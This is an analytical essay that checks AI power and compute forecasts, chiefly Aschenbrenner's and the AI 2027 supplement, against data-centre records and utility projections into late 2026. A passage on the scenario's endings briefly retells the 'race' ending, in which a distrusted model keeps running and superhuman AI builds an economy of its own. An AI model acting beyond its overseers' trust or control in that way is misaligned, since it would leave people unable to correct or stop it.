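Nathan Delisle published the most detailed check of the essay's numbers in June 2025, a year after it appeared. He interpolated between Aschenbrenner's figures for 2024 and 2026 to get targets for mid-2025. Those targets were about 300,000 H100 equivalents and 0.3 GW for the largest cluster, and about 3% of US electricity for all AI.

Delisle found that the largest cluster was behind schedule. The biggest training jobs that companies had disclosed, at xAI and Meta, each used somewhat over 100,000 chips and about 150 MW. That is half the target power, or about seven months behind a path on which power grows 3.2-fold each year. He blamed the difficulty of networking, cooling and powering so many chips in one place, since the companies had already bought enough chips for larger clusters.

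Delisle judged total AI power to be on schedule, at 11–14 GW, or 2.3–2.9% of average US load. But 7–9 GW of that was contracted power that companies expected to receive between 2025 and 2027. It included Meta's 20-year contract for the 1.1 GW output of the Clinton nuclear plant and Microsoft's deal to restart an 835 MW reactor at Three Mile Island. Neither contract meant that AI chips were drawing that power in June 2025. Mytton points out in *AI data center energy in 2026* that even a data centre announcement is only a claim on power and other resources. Without the contracts, Delisle's figure falls to 4–5 GW, or about 1% of US load, which agrees with EPRI's estimate of 5 GW of AI capacity in the United States in August 2025.

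Delisle's conclusion holds up better than his method, because Aschenbrenner's percentages cover the whole world. If the United States had half of the world's AI capacity, EPRI's figure implies about 10 GW worldwide. Dean's estimates, interpolated between the end of 2024 and the end of 2026, give about 12 GW for mid-2025. These figures equal 2.1–2.5% of US production. That is a little short of the 3% target, but close enough for a table that its author calls back-of-the-envelope.

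Later reviews have paid more attention to money and AI capabilities than to power. Harris (2026), in *How did Leopold do?*, had Anthropic's AI model Claude do the research and found investment in infrastructure running ahead of Aschenbrenner's predictions, but his summary gives no figure for power. *A Two-Year Scorecard*, by a forum user called Edison (2026), also graded investment as ahead of schedule and computing as on track. The computing grade relies on Delisle's audit, so it isn't independent evidence, and the scorecard has no entry for electricity. Dubach considers the prediction that power would limit AI well supported, citing waits of up to six years for the largest gas turbines. Those waits support the claim that power is scarce, but it could be scarce whether the largest cluster in 2030 needs 10 GW or 100 GW.

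Stock Alarm calls the prediction of 1 GW clusters by 2026 a "hit" because companies were building sites of that size. Like Delisle, it counts future power as present load.

Published estimates for training runs are much lower. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* charts the largest run to date using Epoch AI's database of models. In August 2026 the record was just over 100 MW, about a tenth of Aschenbrenner's figure for that year. Missing data may explain some of the gap. EPRI notes that developers disclose too little about some models for outsiders to estimate their power use.

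## The AI 2027 compute forecast and its 10-gigawatt company

Dean starts by estimating how many AI chips the world's factories will make each year, whereas Aschenbrenner extends the growth of one training cluster. Dean then adds the new chips to those already running, gives the leading AI company a share, and finally converts the chips into gigawatts. He published the forecast in April 2025, so his figures for 2023 and 2024 are estimates of past years and the rest are projections.

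### From chip factories to 100 million H100e

Each year's output is the area of AI silicon that factories produce, counted in H100-sized chips, multiplied by the average chip's computing power per unit of area, relative to the H100. For 2027, Dean forecasts 25 million H100-sized chips with 2.4 times the H100's computing power per unit of area, or 60 million H100e.

Dean expects chip area to grow by a factor of about 1.65 a year. In his account, the main limits are advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, and high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips depend on. Capacity for both reportedly grew 2.5-fold in 2024, but the leading suppliers expected growth of only about 1.6-fold a year after that. Dean thinks they will double their capacity each year, but he divides by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make, which brings his estimate close to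 the suppliers' own. He sees more room in the supply of silicon wafers, the discs on which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC prints the chips. AI chips took up at most 3% of TSMC's most advanced production lines in 2023, and he calculates that they would need no more than about 40% in 2027 even if output doubled every year.

The AI 2027 compute forecast assumes that computing per unit of chip area grows 1.35-fold a year, the historical trend. It checks this against its early-2025 understanding of Nvidia's plans, in which a Rubin chip would do the work of six H100s with 2.4 times the silicon. Computing per unit of area would then rise 2.5-fold in three years, or 1.36-fold a year. The forecast makes a small error in putting Rubin at 2.4 times the speed of Blackwell, because the three improvements it lists (20% more silicon, a factor of 1.7 from a newer manufacturing process and 10% from other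 changes) multiply to 2.24, which would make Rubin equal to 5.6 H100s.

For 2027, Dean raises chip density from the trend's 2.2 times the H100's to 2.4 times, because AI systems in the story help design that year's chips. This adds about 5 million H100e, so about 95 million of the 100 million don't depend on the story.

| Year | AI chip area (H100-sized chips) | Computing per area (H100 = 1) | New H100e | H100e in use at year end | kW per H100e | Total AI power |
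|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 million | 0.66 | 2 million | 4 million | 1.3 | 5 GW |
| 2024 | 5.5 million | 0.90 | 5 million | 8.5 million | 1.0 | 9 GW |
| 2025 | 9 million | 1.22 | 11 million | 18 million | 0.75 | 15 GW |
| 2026 | 16 million | 1.64 | 25 million | 40 million | 0.70 | 29 GW |
| 2027 | 25 million | 2.4 | 60 million | 100 million | 0.55 | 62 GW |

### Checking the power figures

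The watts in the table are for each year's new chips, so Dean's 62 GW for 2027 is the previous 29 GW plus 33 GW for the chips added that year. The same sum exceeds his totals for 2025 and 2026 by about 2 GW and 3.5 GW, because he assumes that chips last roughly four years and removes old ones. He doesn't seem to remove any in 2027. Removing the 2 million H100e from 2023 would lower the 2027 total by 2–3 GW, which is small next to the other uncertainties.

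Total AI power grows by 6 GW in 2025, 14 GW in 2026 and 33 GW in 2027, so the world would have to connect more than half of the 62 GW in 2027. Kokotajlo and his co-authors consider their scenario much better grounded through 2026 than afterward.

The weakest input is the power per chip. Dean allows 1,000 W of peak data-centre power for an H100, but SemiAnalysis puts the server alone at 1,275 W per chip. He allows 1,700 W for a Blackwell chip equivalent to 2.5 H100s, or 680 W per H100e, while the GB200 rack needs about 900 W per H100e including the facility's overheads. For Rubin he assumed 25% more computing per watt than Blackwell. The racks Nvidia later specified deliver about 80% more computing per watt than the GB200, at least for developers who can train in 4-bit formats. Dean says in a footnote that Nvidia has released firmer details about Rubin and that the forecast doesn't use them.

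Dean's errors for the three chips partly cancel. With the facility rates for real hardware and a four-year chip life, his chip counts imply about 71 GW at the end of 2027 if every Blackwell chip matches the GB200 and every chip sold in 2027 is a Rubin. The later GB300 rack does 50% more computing in Dean's units. If it drew no more power than the GB200 and made up all of the 2026 sales, the total would be about 63 GW. If only half of the chips sold in 2027 were Rubins, the range would be 66–83 GW. These totals assume that all the chips are Nvidia's, but Dean estimates that the company supplied only about 60% of AI computing in 2023 and 2024. Still, his 62 GW is at the low end of what his own chip count implies.

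The difference is larger for the end of 2026, before Rubin chips can lower the average. The same rates give roughly 35–45 GW, compared with his 29 GW.

### The leading company's share

Dean projects that the leading company's share of the world's AI computing will rise from about 5% at the end of 2024 to 15–20% at the end of 2027. The world total grows 2.25-fold a year and the company's share 1.5-fold, so its computing grows 3.4-fold a year, from 460,000 H100e to 15–20 million. Dean assumes the share will grow because he expects AI companies' revenue to pay for the expansion and their cloud partners to build for them. The company would own 6% of the world's chips, at a cost of about $90 billion, which matches his figure of $15,000 per H100e.

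At the world average of 0.62 kW per H100-equivalent (H100e), 15–20 million H100e need 9.3–12.4 GW, so the forecast's 10 GW corresponds to about 16 million. If the company had only the newest chips, at 0.55 kW per H100e, it would need 8–11 GW. New York City uses about 10 GW in summer, according to Fortune (2025).

In a blog post about the scenario, Friedman gave OpenBrain 100 million H100e and 70 GW, far more than the supplement does, and a reader pointed out that 100 million H100e was roughly the whole world's computing. The mistake is understandable, because a footnote in the scenario gives OpenBrain's project 100 million H100e in September 2027, while the main text gives the company a fifth of the world total. The reader's own figure of 5.4 GW for December 2027 is also hard to reconcile with the 10 GW in the supplement's summary.

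The forecast includes more than one company of this size. Dean expects the largest two or three AI companies each to have 15–20% of the world's computing, and he says his "leading company" can stand for any of the top three. In his projection, OpenAI has 20% and the part of Google that works on general AI has 16%, or another 10 GW. Two or three such companies would need about 20–35 GW in total.

### Training uses about 2 of the 10 gigawatts

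Most of this power doesn't have to be in one place. At the end of 2027 the leading company uses 35% of its computing for research experiments, 22% for generating training data, 20% for training runs, 13% for serving customers, 6% for running AI researchers and 4% for monitoring. The scenario's 600,000 AI researchers would need only about 0.6 GW, although the experiments they order take another 3.5 GW.

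Dean lists the world's H100e during each training run, the leading company's share of them and the fraction of that share used for training. The product of the three is the number of H100e in each run. For Agent-2, which the company trains through most of 2026, it is 38 million × 14% × 36%, or 1.9 million. The power column uses the average for all chips in use at the time, interpolated from his yearly totals.

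| Model in the scenario | Training period | Operations | H100e used for training | Facility power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | October 2024 – May 2025 | 10²⁷ | 0.24 million | 0.2 GW |
| Agent-1 | July 2025 – February 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ | 0.65 million | 0.5 GW |
| Agent-2 | April 2026 – March 2027 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 1.9 million | 1.4 GW |
| Agent-3 | March – August 2027 | 10²⁸ more | 2.3 million | 1.5 GW |
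| Agent-4 | August – December 2027 | 10²⁸ more | 2.9 million | 1.8 GW |

The number of operations forecast for training Agent-2 is mostly consistent with the number of chips. Running at full speed for a year, 1.9 million H100e could perform about 6 × 10²⁸ operations, so training Agent-2 would require about 35% utilisation. Dean assumes that rate for pre-training, but he expects more than half of training in 2026 to be post-training, at 20% utilisation. Combining the two rates would lower the total to about 1.5 × 10²⁸ operations.

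Even 2 GW of training may not require a single 2 GW site. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes three huge data centres that generate training data in March 2027 and two more that update the model. If those two did all the training, each would draw about 0.75 GW. Sites of that size already exist. Epoch AI estimates that the largest reached 946 MW in June 2026.

### Where the story puts its gigawatts

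In AI 2027, OpenBrain has 2.5 million H100e and 2 GW online in late 2025, spread over several campuses across the country, and is building enough to at least double that during 2026. This works out to 0.8 kW per H100e, close to the average in Dean's table for that date. Kokotajlo and colleagues call the network a cluster because fibre links worth billions of dollars let the campuses work almost as if they were next door to each other. They write that it could train a model with 10²⁸ operations in 150 days. That would take all 2.5 million H100e at about 31% utilisation, so in this passage the whole company is one training cluster. By 2027 the company divides its chips among too many tasks for this to apply.

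The largest single site in the story is Chinese. In mid-2026 the government creates a development zone at Tianwan, which the scenario describes as the world's largest nuclear power plant, and directs most of the country's new AI chips there. The site has 2 million H100e drawing 2 GW in February 2027, and 5 million drawing 4 GW in August. It is the only data centre in the story with a named source of power. The plant predates the zone, which has enough electricity for the world's largest centralised cluster at least a year before it has the chips. The story mentions over 5 GW of new AI demand in the United States in 2025 but never where the power comes from.

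### Shares of the US system

The leading company's 10 GW is 0.8% of US power capacity by Dean's count, but 2% of average output. This comparison, like the same one for his 50 GW, treats the power system as fixed. The harder test is to compare the new demand with how fast supply can grow.

Dean expects US generating capacity to rise by 70 GW, from 1.28 TW in early 2025 to 1.35 TW at the end of 2027. Over roughly the same period, US AI data centres would grow from about 8 GW to 50 GW. If the new plants delivered 40% of their maximum on average, as the existing ones do, they would supply 28 GW. The extra 42 GW of data centres, running at 80% of their maximum, would use 34 GW, so older plants would have to run for more hours to cover the difference.

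Construction has gone faster than he expected. Nameplate capacity was already about 1,370 GW at the end of 2025, although part of the gap from his forecast exists because his starting figure was below the official total.

The 50 GW itself could be too high. It is about 80% of the world total, and Dean projects that US companies will own 87% of the world's AI chips, which leaves them little room to build abroad. Kokotajlo and colleagues give US companies 70% of the world's computing in August 2027. At the end of that year, this share would be 43 GW even if every chip were in the United States. If the United States had half of the world's chips, as Epoch AI assumes, it would need 31 GW.

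### What the forecast leaves out

Dean calculates power last, and it has no effect on the earlier steps, so a shortage of electricity can't slow anything down in his forecast. He considers wafers, packaging and memory as possible limits on the number of chips, but doesn't model where companies would put the chips, how long a grid connection takes or who would build the power plants. His $1 trillion of spending on AI data centres in 2027 covers on-site cooling and electrical equipment, with no separate allowance for generation.

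This omission matters most in 2027. If suppliers could connect only half of the 33 GW, 30 million H100e would lack power, and the computing in use would grow from 40 million to 70 million H100e that year instead of to 100 million. The leading company could outbid others for the sites that did have power, so the forecast of its 10 GW is safer than that of the world's 62 GW. The forecast as a whole is best read as an estimate of how much power would be needed to run the chips that factories could make.

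### The endings after 2027

Dean's projections stop in December 2027, but he expects chip production to grow more slowly after that, because AI will have used up the spare wafer capacity. Growth in chip area would fall from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. Extending his table at that rate, using his trends for computing per area and per watt and assuming a four-year chip life, gives about 215 GW of AI power worldwide at the end of 2030. That is less than half the 485 GW in Aschenbrenner's worldwide table.

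In both of the scenario's endings, superhuman AI removes such limits. In the "race" ending, the company keeps using a model that its researchers distrust, and AI-run factories make a million robots a month by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that the economy of these factory zones would double in about a year, or faster while it can trade with the rest of the economy. In early 2030 the robot economy covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. The "slowdown" ending has fusion power by 2029. Neither ending gives a total in gigawatts. If AI's power use in the United States doubled yearly from 50 GW at the end of 2027, as the robot economy does, it would reach 400 GW at the end of 2030, about four-fifths of the country's average electricity output in 2025.

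The scenario argues that construction could be this fast because superhuman AI would direct every worker and supplier. As a precedent it cites, with heavy scepticism, a claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centres in about a tenth of the usual time. The precedent is also a data centre, which is quicker to build than a power plant or a transmission line.

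The slowdown ending also describes a much larger company than Dean's forecast does. In November 2027 the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to have OpenBrain's rivals sell it most of their computing. OpenBrain's share of the world's computing rises from 20% to 50%, or about 31 GW by the end of the year. The transfer needs no new power plants, because the chips are already running in the rivals' data centres.

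### The authors' own grades

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, compared its predictions for 2025 with events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). Across the quantities they compared, they found that overall progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. They judged growth in computing "mostly on pace", except perhaps for the largest training run. Their best guess was that no company had trained a model with substantially more computing than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but they stress that they are very unsure about this because companies reveal so little.

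Seven of their 15 graded predictions concerned computing. Counting every prediction equally raises the average pace to 75%. They prefer to average by category because they are less uncertain about the amount of computing than about what it will achieve. The post gives no separate result for power.

Revenue, which has to pay for the gigawatts, was slightly ahead of the forecast. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion. One of the graders later wrote, in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, that revenue had since moved further ahead. Dean forecasts that the leading company will earn $140 billion in 2027 and spend $100 billion of it on computing.

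Revisions since then have mostly changed the dates. At 65% of the original pace, the move from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expect training compute to grow more slowly, which shifts that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, updated its model of AI timelines at the end of 2025 and had published a newer scenario, AI 2040, by August 2026, as AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) mentions. Dean's supplement still has its power figures from April 2025.

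The 10 GW company now looks more plausible than the AI researchers it was supposed to run. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's data-centre capacity in 2025 at 1.9 GW, almost the same as OpenBrain's 2 GW, and reports that OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. That forecast reflects what OpenAI hopes to obtain, and the company has reasons to plan for more than it will get. But outside forecasters also expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5–6 GW each by the end of 2026, while Dean's shares imply a little over 4 GW for the leading company at that point.

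## What had been built by late 2026, and where the trend points

By late 2026, enough data centers had been finished to check the scenarios' figures for that year. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, listed Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest AI site in the world, with about 1,037 MW of IT power. Colossus 2, the second Memphis site of Elon Musk's AI company (formerly xAI, now SpaceXAI), had 946 MW, and Stargate Abilene in Texas, part of OpenAI's Stargate building programme, had 824 MW. By 30 November, Epoch AI had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW, which put it ahead of New Carlisle.

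| Site | Chip owner | Users | IT power, 30 November 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

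A facility needs more power than its machines alone. At Epoch AI's default ratios of facility power to machine power, 1.2 for Amazon and 1.4 for SpaceXAI, New Carlisle needs about 1.2 GW and Colossus 2 about 1.7 GW when every machine runs at its rated power. Abilene's eight buildings need about 1.2 GW.

### How Epoch AI estimates a site's power

Few companies publish the power of their sites, so Epoch AI works from satellite images, permits and company statements. The most useful thing in an image is the cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans. The site's power then follows:

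IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, the images show seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and the model estimates their cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

When Epoch AI knows how many chips a site has, it uses its more reliable chip-count formula instead. It could use both methods for Colossus 2. SpaceX's S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before first selling shares to the public, describes three phases of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), the servers for these chips need at least 830 MW, or 946 MW of IT power once storage and networks are included. The cooling equipment in the June images suggested about 850 MW, and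 the site's gas turbines suggested about 900 MW.

Estimates can be wrong when analysts misidentify equipment. Epoch AI first mistook the condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Where other evidence was available for comparison, the cooling model's estimates were 77% to 118% of the reference value. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. That range is 740 to 1,450 MW for New Carlisle and 590 to 1,150 MW for Abilene, so the ranking of the largest sites is uncertain.

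New Carlisle's power capacity is hard to estimate because Amazon cools the site with outside air, so there are no large cooling units to count. The best evidence is an October 2025 statement by the head of Amazon's cloud business that about 500,000 of the company's Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. That fits the 398 MW that Epoch AI gives the first seven buildings. The evidence is weaker that two more buildings opened in October 2026 and took the site past 1 GW. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) bases that date on a rule of thumb about how long buildings take to start operating after their roofs go on. The latest satellite image is from 3 June, when workers were still installing generators and cooling equipment at both buildings.

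### The scenarios' figures for 2026

Aschenbrenner expected a training cluster of about 1 GW and 1 million H100 equivalents in 2026. Colossus 2 and Abilene both match that in power and computing capacity, so his figure was right as a forecast of the largest site.

His figure was for a cluster that trains one model, though, and there is no public evidence that a single run has used a whole gigawatt site. Three companies share Colossus 2, and SpaceXAI opened it as separate clusters, the first with 110,000 GB200 processors and the second with 110,000 GB300s. Grok 3's training did use a whole site, but a smaller one. It ran on about 100,000 H100s, all that Colossus 1 had in September 2024. The largest training runs on public record still draw around 100–150 MW.

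One reason for the gap is that developers spend most of their research computing on other things. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, reports that final training runs took less than a quarter of research computing at each of the three developers Epoch AI could measure, OpenAI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. Developers may also have done larger runs without disclosing them. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025), Epoch AI extrapolated the growth of training runs and estimated that the largest run two years later would use about 2.5 million H100e, close to the 2.9 million in Dean's forecast for the last model in AI 2027. On Blackwell or Vera Rubin hardware, a run of that size would need 1.2–2.3 GW, at least eight times the power of the largest known run, and more chips than any site had in November 2026.

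Dean's figure for all AI at the end of 2026 is 29 GW. Nobody meters worldwide AI power use, so the estimates start from chips. Epoch AI calculates that running every AI chip the major manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 GW, counting 2.5 W of facility power for each watt of the chip's own rating. Epoch AI's method for individual sites implies a slightly lower multiplier of 2.1–2.4, which would give a total of 25–29 GW. Dean expected 15 GW at that date. Most of the gap comes from the power assumed per chip, since Dean's total works out to 0.83 kW per H100e and Epoch AI's to 1.2–1.5 kW. The chip counts are closer, with 18 million H100e in use in Dean's forecast and 20.2 million sold in Epoch AI's count.

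The best available figure for the world's AI power capacity in late 2026 comes from scaling up the sites that Epoch AI tracks. At the end of November, its database covered 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power. Epoch AI estimates that the database covers 46% of the world's working AI computing, with a 90% interval of 30–79%. Dividing 20.4 GW by 46% gives about 44 GW of facility power worldwide, and the interval gives 26–68 GW. The central figure is probably low, because most of the tracked sites opened in 2024 or later and have more efficient chips than the rest of the world's stock.

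A second calculation gives a similar answer. Ostrovsky reports that data centre power needs have been roughly doubling each year. If the 25–30 GW needed for chips sold by the end of 2025 grew at that rate, and chips take about three months to install, the chips running at the end of 2026 would need 42–50 GW. Both calculations use Epoch AI's data on chip sales, so they would share any error in it.

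AI capacity was therefore probably about 50% larger than Dean projected. His own chip count also implies 35–45 GW if each chip gets the power that real hardware needs. Epoch AI puts average use at 60–80% of capacity, or 26–35 GW if the total is 44 GW. Dean's 29 GW falls within that range, but his figure is for peak power, not average use.

The Chinese part of AI 2027 is much further from anything observed. The scenario puts 2 million H100e and 2 GW at Tianwan by February 2027. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's site at Zhangbei had about 130,000 H100e in early 2026, and Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Outsiders can see less of Chinese sites, where buildings often cover the substations, but a 2 GW site would be hard to hide.

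### Planned sites

Epoch AI lists a future site only if construction has begun and completion looks likely. These were the largest by planned size in November 2026:

| Site | Planned IT power | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
| New Carlisle | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | 1,632 MW | 2028 |
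| Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW | 2027 |

Epoch AI puts the planned size of New Carlisle at 1,925 MW, or 2.3 GW with cooling and losses. An independent New York Times report, *At Amazon's biggest data centre, everything is supersized for AI* by Weise and Metz, gives a similar figure of 2.2 GW over some 30 buildings.

Aschenbrenner expects one training cluster to draw 10 GW in 2028. The five sites in the table, each owned by a different company, add up to 9.1 GW of IT power, or 11–13 GW of facility power. It would take nearly all of them to match that one cluster.

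SpaceX has the most ambitious plan. In August 2026 Musk said that the company aimed to add 6–8 GW of data centres in 2027. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026), in *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, argue that SpaceX will have 2 GW at the end of 2026 and is on track for about 10 GW a year later. The 2 GW figure is plausible, since Colossus 2 needs about 1.7 GW and the older Colossus 1 roughly 0.3 GW. Their forecast for 2027 depends on how fast SpaceX can build. SpaceX expanded the gas plant that serves Colossus 2 from 27 turbines to 69 between February and July 2026, and they expected one new building to go from its first walls to 450–500 MW in about five months.

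Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis mention that SpaceX built the 300 MW Colossus 1 in 122 days, but according to Ostrovsky, it finished only a first phase of about 140 MW in that time. SemiAnalysis shares its list of suitable sites only with paying subscribers, so others can't check whether enough sites exist. Adding 8 GW in 2027 would mean building more than four times the present capacity of Colossus 2 in 12 months, when Colossus 2 itself took 21 months from the first land clearing. It would cost $400 billion at SemiAnalysis's price of $50 billion per gigawatt.

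If SpaceX succeeds, it will have 10 GW, as much as AI 2027 gives its leading company at the same date. SemiAnalysis assumes in its projection that SpaceX rents out half of the capacity it adds in 2027, which would leave at most about 6 GW for its own use. Its customers would count the rest as theirs, so adding up companies' announcements can count the same gigawatt twice.

### How announced dates compared with delivery

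When Epoch AI launched its database in November 2025, it forecast when five sites would pass 1 GW of facility power. The table compares those forecasts with its later records of IT power, converted at 1.2 for New Carlisle and 1.4 for the others. (Abilene's ratio is slightly higher, which doesn't change the result.)

| Site | Forecast date for 1 GW | Date in later records | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
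| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 | 2 months |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | June 2026 | 4 months |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 | not reached by 30 November | over 8 months |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | not reached by 30 November | over 6 months |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | November 2026 | 4 months |

None of the sites was early. Epoch AI gives the dates for its largest sites a margin of error of about three months either way, so the delay at New Carlisle may not be real. Prometheus is a poor comparison because Epoch AI narrowed its definition of the site in April 2026, dropping five data centres and a tent building that, according to an industry expert, belong to Meta's ordinary operations. Microsoft's site near Atlanta was a borderline case from the start and may be smaller than Epoch AI thought.

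Outside estimates of a site's power can be too high, as one was for Abilene. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that the site's first two buildings took 12 months from the start of vertical construction, faster than any other the energy research firm had measured. Epoch AI then assumed that the next buildings would follow quickly, and put the site at about 600 MW of facility power by 1 April 2026. Later that month, a post by Oracle implied that only 200 MW was running, or about 300 MW with cooling and losses. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records the correction, which moved the 600 MW to late May and the last two buildings from July to November. Both new dates match Epoch AI's later records. The buildings due in late May gave the site 421 MW of IT power, or about 600 MW for the whole facility. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* shows a revision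 to 618 MW of IT power on 28 October and a further rise to 824 MW on 1 November.

Companies' own dates have slipped too. xAI expected to build Colossus 2 in 12 months, but it took about 15 to pass 1 GW. That was still far quicker than New Carlisle, which took 25 months from the first land clearing. Epoch AI notes that companies also define "operational" differently, with some counting from the day a building has power and others from the day its chips start work.

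Plans further from completion have changed more. OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene after construction had begun, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, and Epoch AI now lists Microsoft as the expansion's user. The town of Lordstown, Ohio, which has another Stargate site, has banned future data centres. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected Microsoft to finish Fairwater Wisconsin by September 2027, but a year later it had moved the date to the second quarter of 2028. It also cut its figure for the planned computing capacity of a site at Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100e.

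So far, gigawatt sites already under construction have tended to come online a few months late. Such a delay matters little to a scenario that runs to 2030, but it is serious for AI 2027, in which more than half of the world's AI power is added in a single year.

### What the trends measure

Forecasts of the largest AI installation in 2030 differ by more than a factor of ten, partly because they measure different things.

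| What grows | Growth per year | Value in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity of the largest site | 3.3-fold | about 190 million H100e |
| IT power of the largest site | 2.3-fold | about 37 GW |
| Power of the leading AI supercomputer | 2-fold | 9 GW |
| Power of the largest training run | 2.2–2.9-fold | 4–16 GW |
| Aschenbrenner's training cluster | 3.2-fold | 100 GW |

The first two values for 2030 are extrapolated from Colossus 2 to the end of that year using Epoch AI's growth rates. Epoch AI doesn't make that extrapolation itself, and its data on future sites stop in 2028.

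Epoch AI calculated the first trend from ten observations of the largest site's computing capacity between August 2024 and mid-2026, and found that the record doubles every seven months. Ten points are few, and when the institute varied them at random within their likely errors, the estimated growth rate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year. The trend has held up since, giving about 1.46 million H100e for 30 November 2026, when Colossus 2 had 1.475 million.

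The record for IT power grows more slowly than the record for computing, doubling every ten months. The two rates imply that computing per watt improves by about 43% a year, close to the 40% that EPRI reports for leading AI chips. If both trends continued, one site would have Aschenbrenner's 100 million H100e by mid-2030, in line with his schedule, but it would need only a fraction of his 100 GW.

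The supercomputer trend is older and slower. Epoch AI's study of more than 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, as summarized in a piece republished by Human Progress, found that the leading system's electricity demand doubled every year. Five doublings from Colossus 1's demand of about 300 MW in 2025 would give 9.6 GW in 2030, roughly the study's figure for that year.

Epoch AI and EPRI forecast only the power of a single training run, by dividing the growth in computation by the growth in chip efficiency and run length. Epoch AI expects runs to get only 10–20% longer each year through 2030, a slower increase than in the past, because developers don't want to wait many months for each new model. If computation grows 4.5-fold a year, efficiency 40% and run length 15%, power grows 2.8-fold a year. The range extends down to the historical rate of 2.2-fold because developers may let computation grow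 more slowly, instead of buying more chips, if runs can't get longer.

All of these are extrapolations, and none includes the time it takes to supply the power. Ostrovsky, who also projects about 10 GW for training by the end of the decade, points out that the largest power plant in the United States has a capacity of only about 7 GW.

### From 1 GW to 100 GW

How fast would the largest site have to grow to reach 100 GW at the end of 2030? Starting from New Carlisle's 1.04 GW on 6 November 2026, it has to grow 96-fold in 4.15 years:

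(100 ÷ 1.04)^(1 ÷ 4.15) ≈ 3.0 a year

That calculation compares IT power with Aschenbrenner's facility power. Colossus 2 has 1.7 GW of facility power, and growing from there to 100 GW by the end of 2030 would require a 2.7-fold increase each year. The record for a single site has been growing 2.3-fold a year, and at that pace it would reach 100 GW in the autumn of 2031. On this evidence alone, Aschenbrenner's date looks too early by less than a year.

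The sites now under construction suggest a longer delay. If the record kept doubling every ten months, the largest site would have about 4 GW of IT power by mid-2028. The largest site Epoch AI expects by then is Fairwater Wisconsin, with 2.3 GW of IT power, or about 2.7 GW including cooling and losses. SpaceX could build something larger, although Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect it to look for land across the country rather than put all its new capacity in one place. If the record is 2.7 GW in mid-2028, it would have to grow about fourfold a year to reach 100 GW by the end of 2030, well above its growth rate since 2024.

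## Utility and agency forecasts compared with the scenarios

Epoch AI's records cover individual sites. Utilities and government agencies forecast demand for whole regions or countries, because they have to decide years in advance how many power plants and transmission lines to build. We can't compare their figures directly with those in the scenarios, because most of the forecasts cover all data centres, not only AI, and some measure energy while others measure peak power.

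### The main forecasts

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projects that data centres worldwide will use 1,000 TWh in 2030, about twice as much as now. AI sites account for about 75% of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's article on the agency's World Energy Outlook 2026, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports that the agency counts 120 GW of data centres today and expects another 120 GW by the end of the decade.

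The IEA also uses satellite images to track 93 large AI sites. Their combined capacity rose from under 2 GW to 17 GW in the two years to September 2026, and the agency expects it to reach about 50 GW once the sites are finished. Two months later, Epoch AI counted a similar 20.4 GW across 99 sites. When finished, the IEA's 93 sites together would have about half the power of Aschenbrenner's single cluster for 2030.

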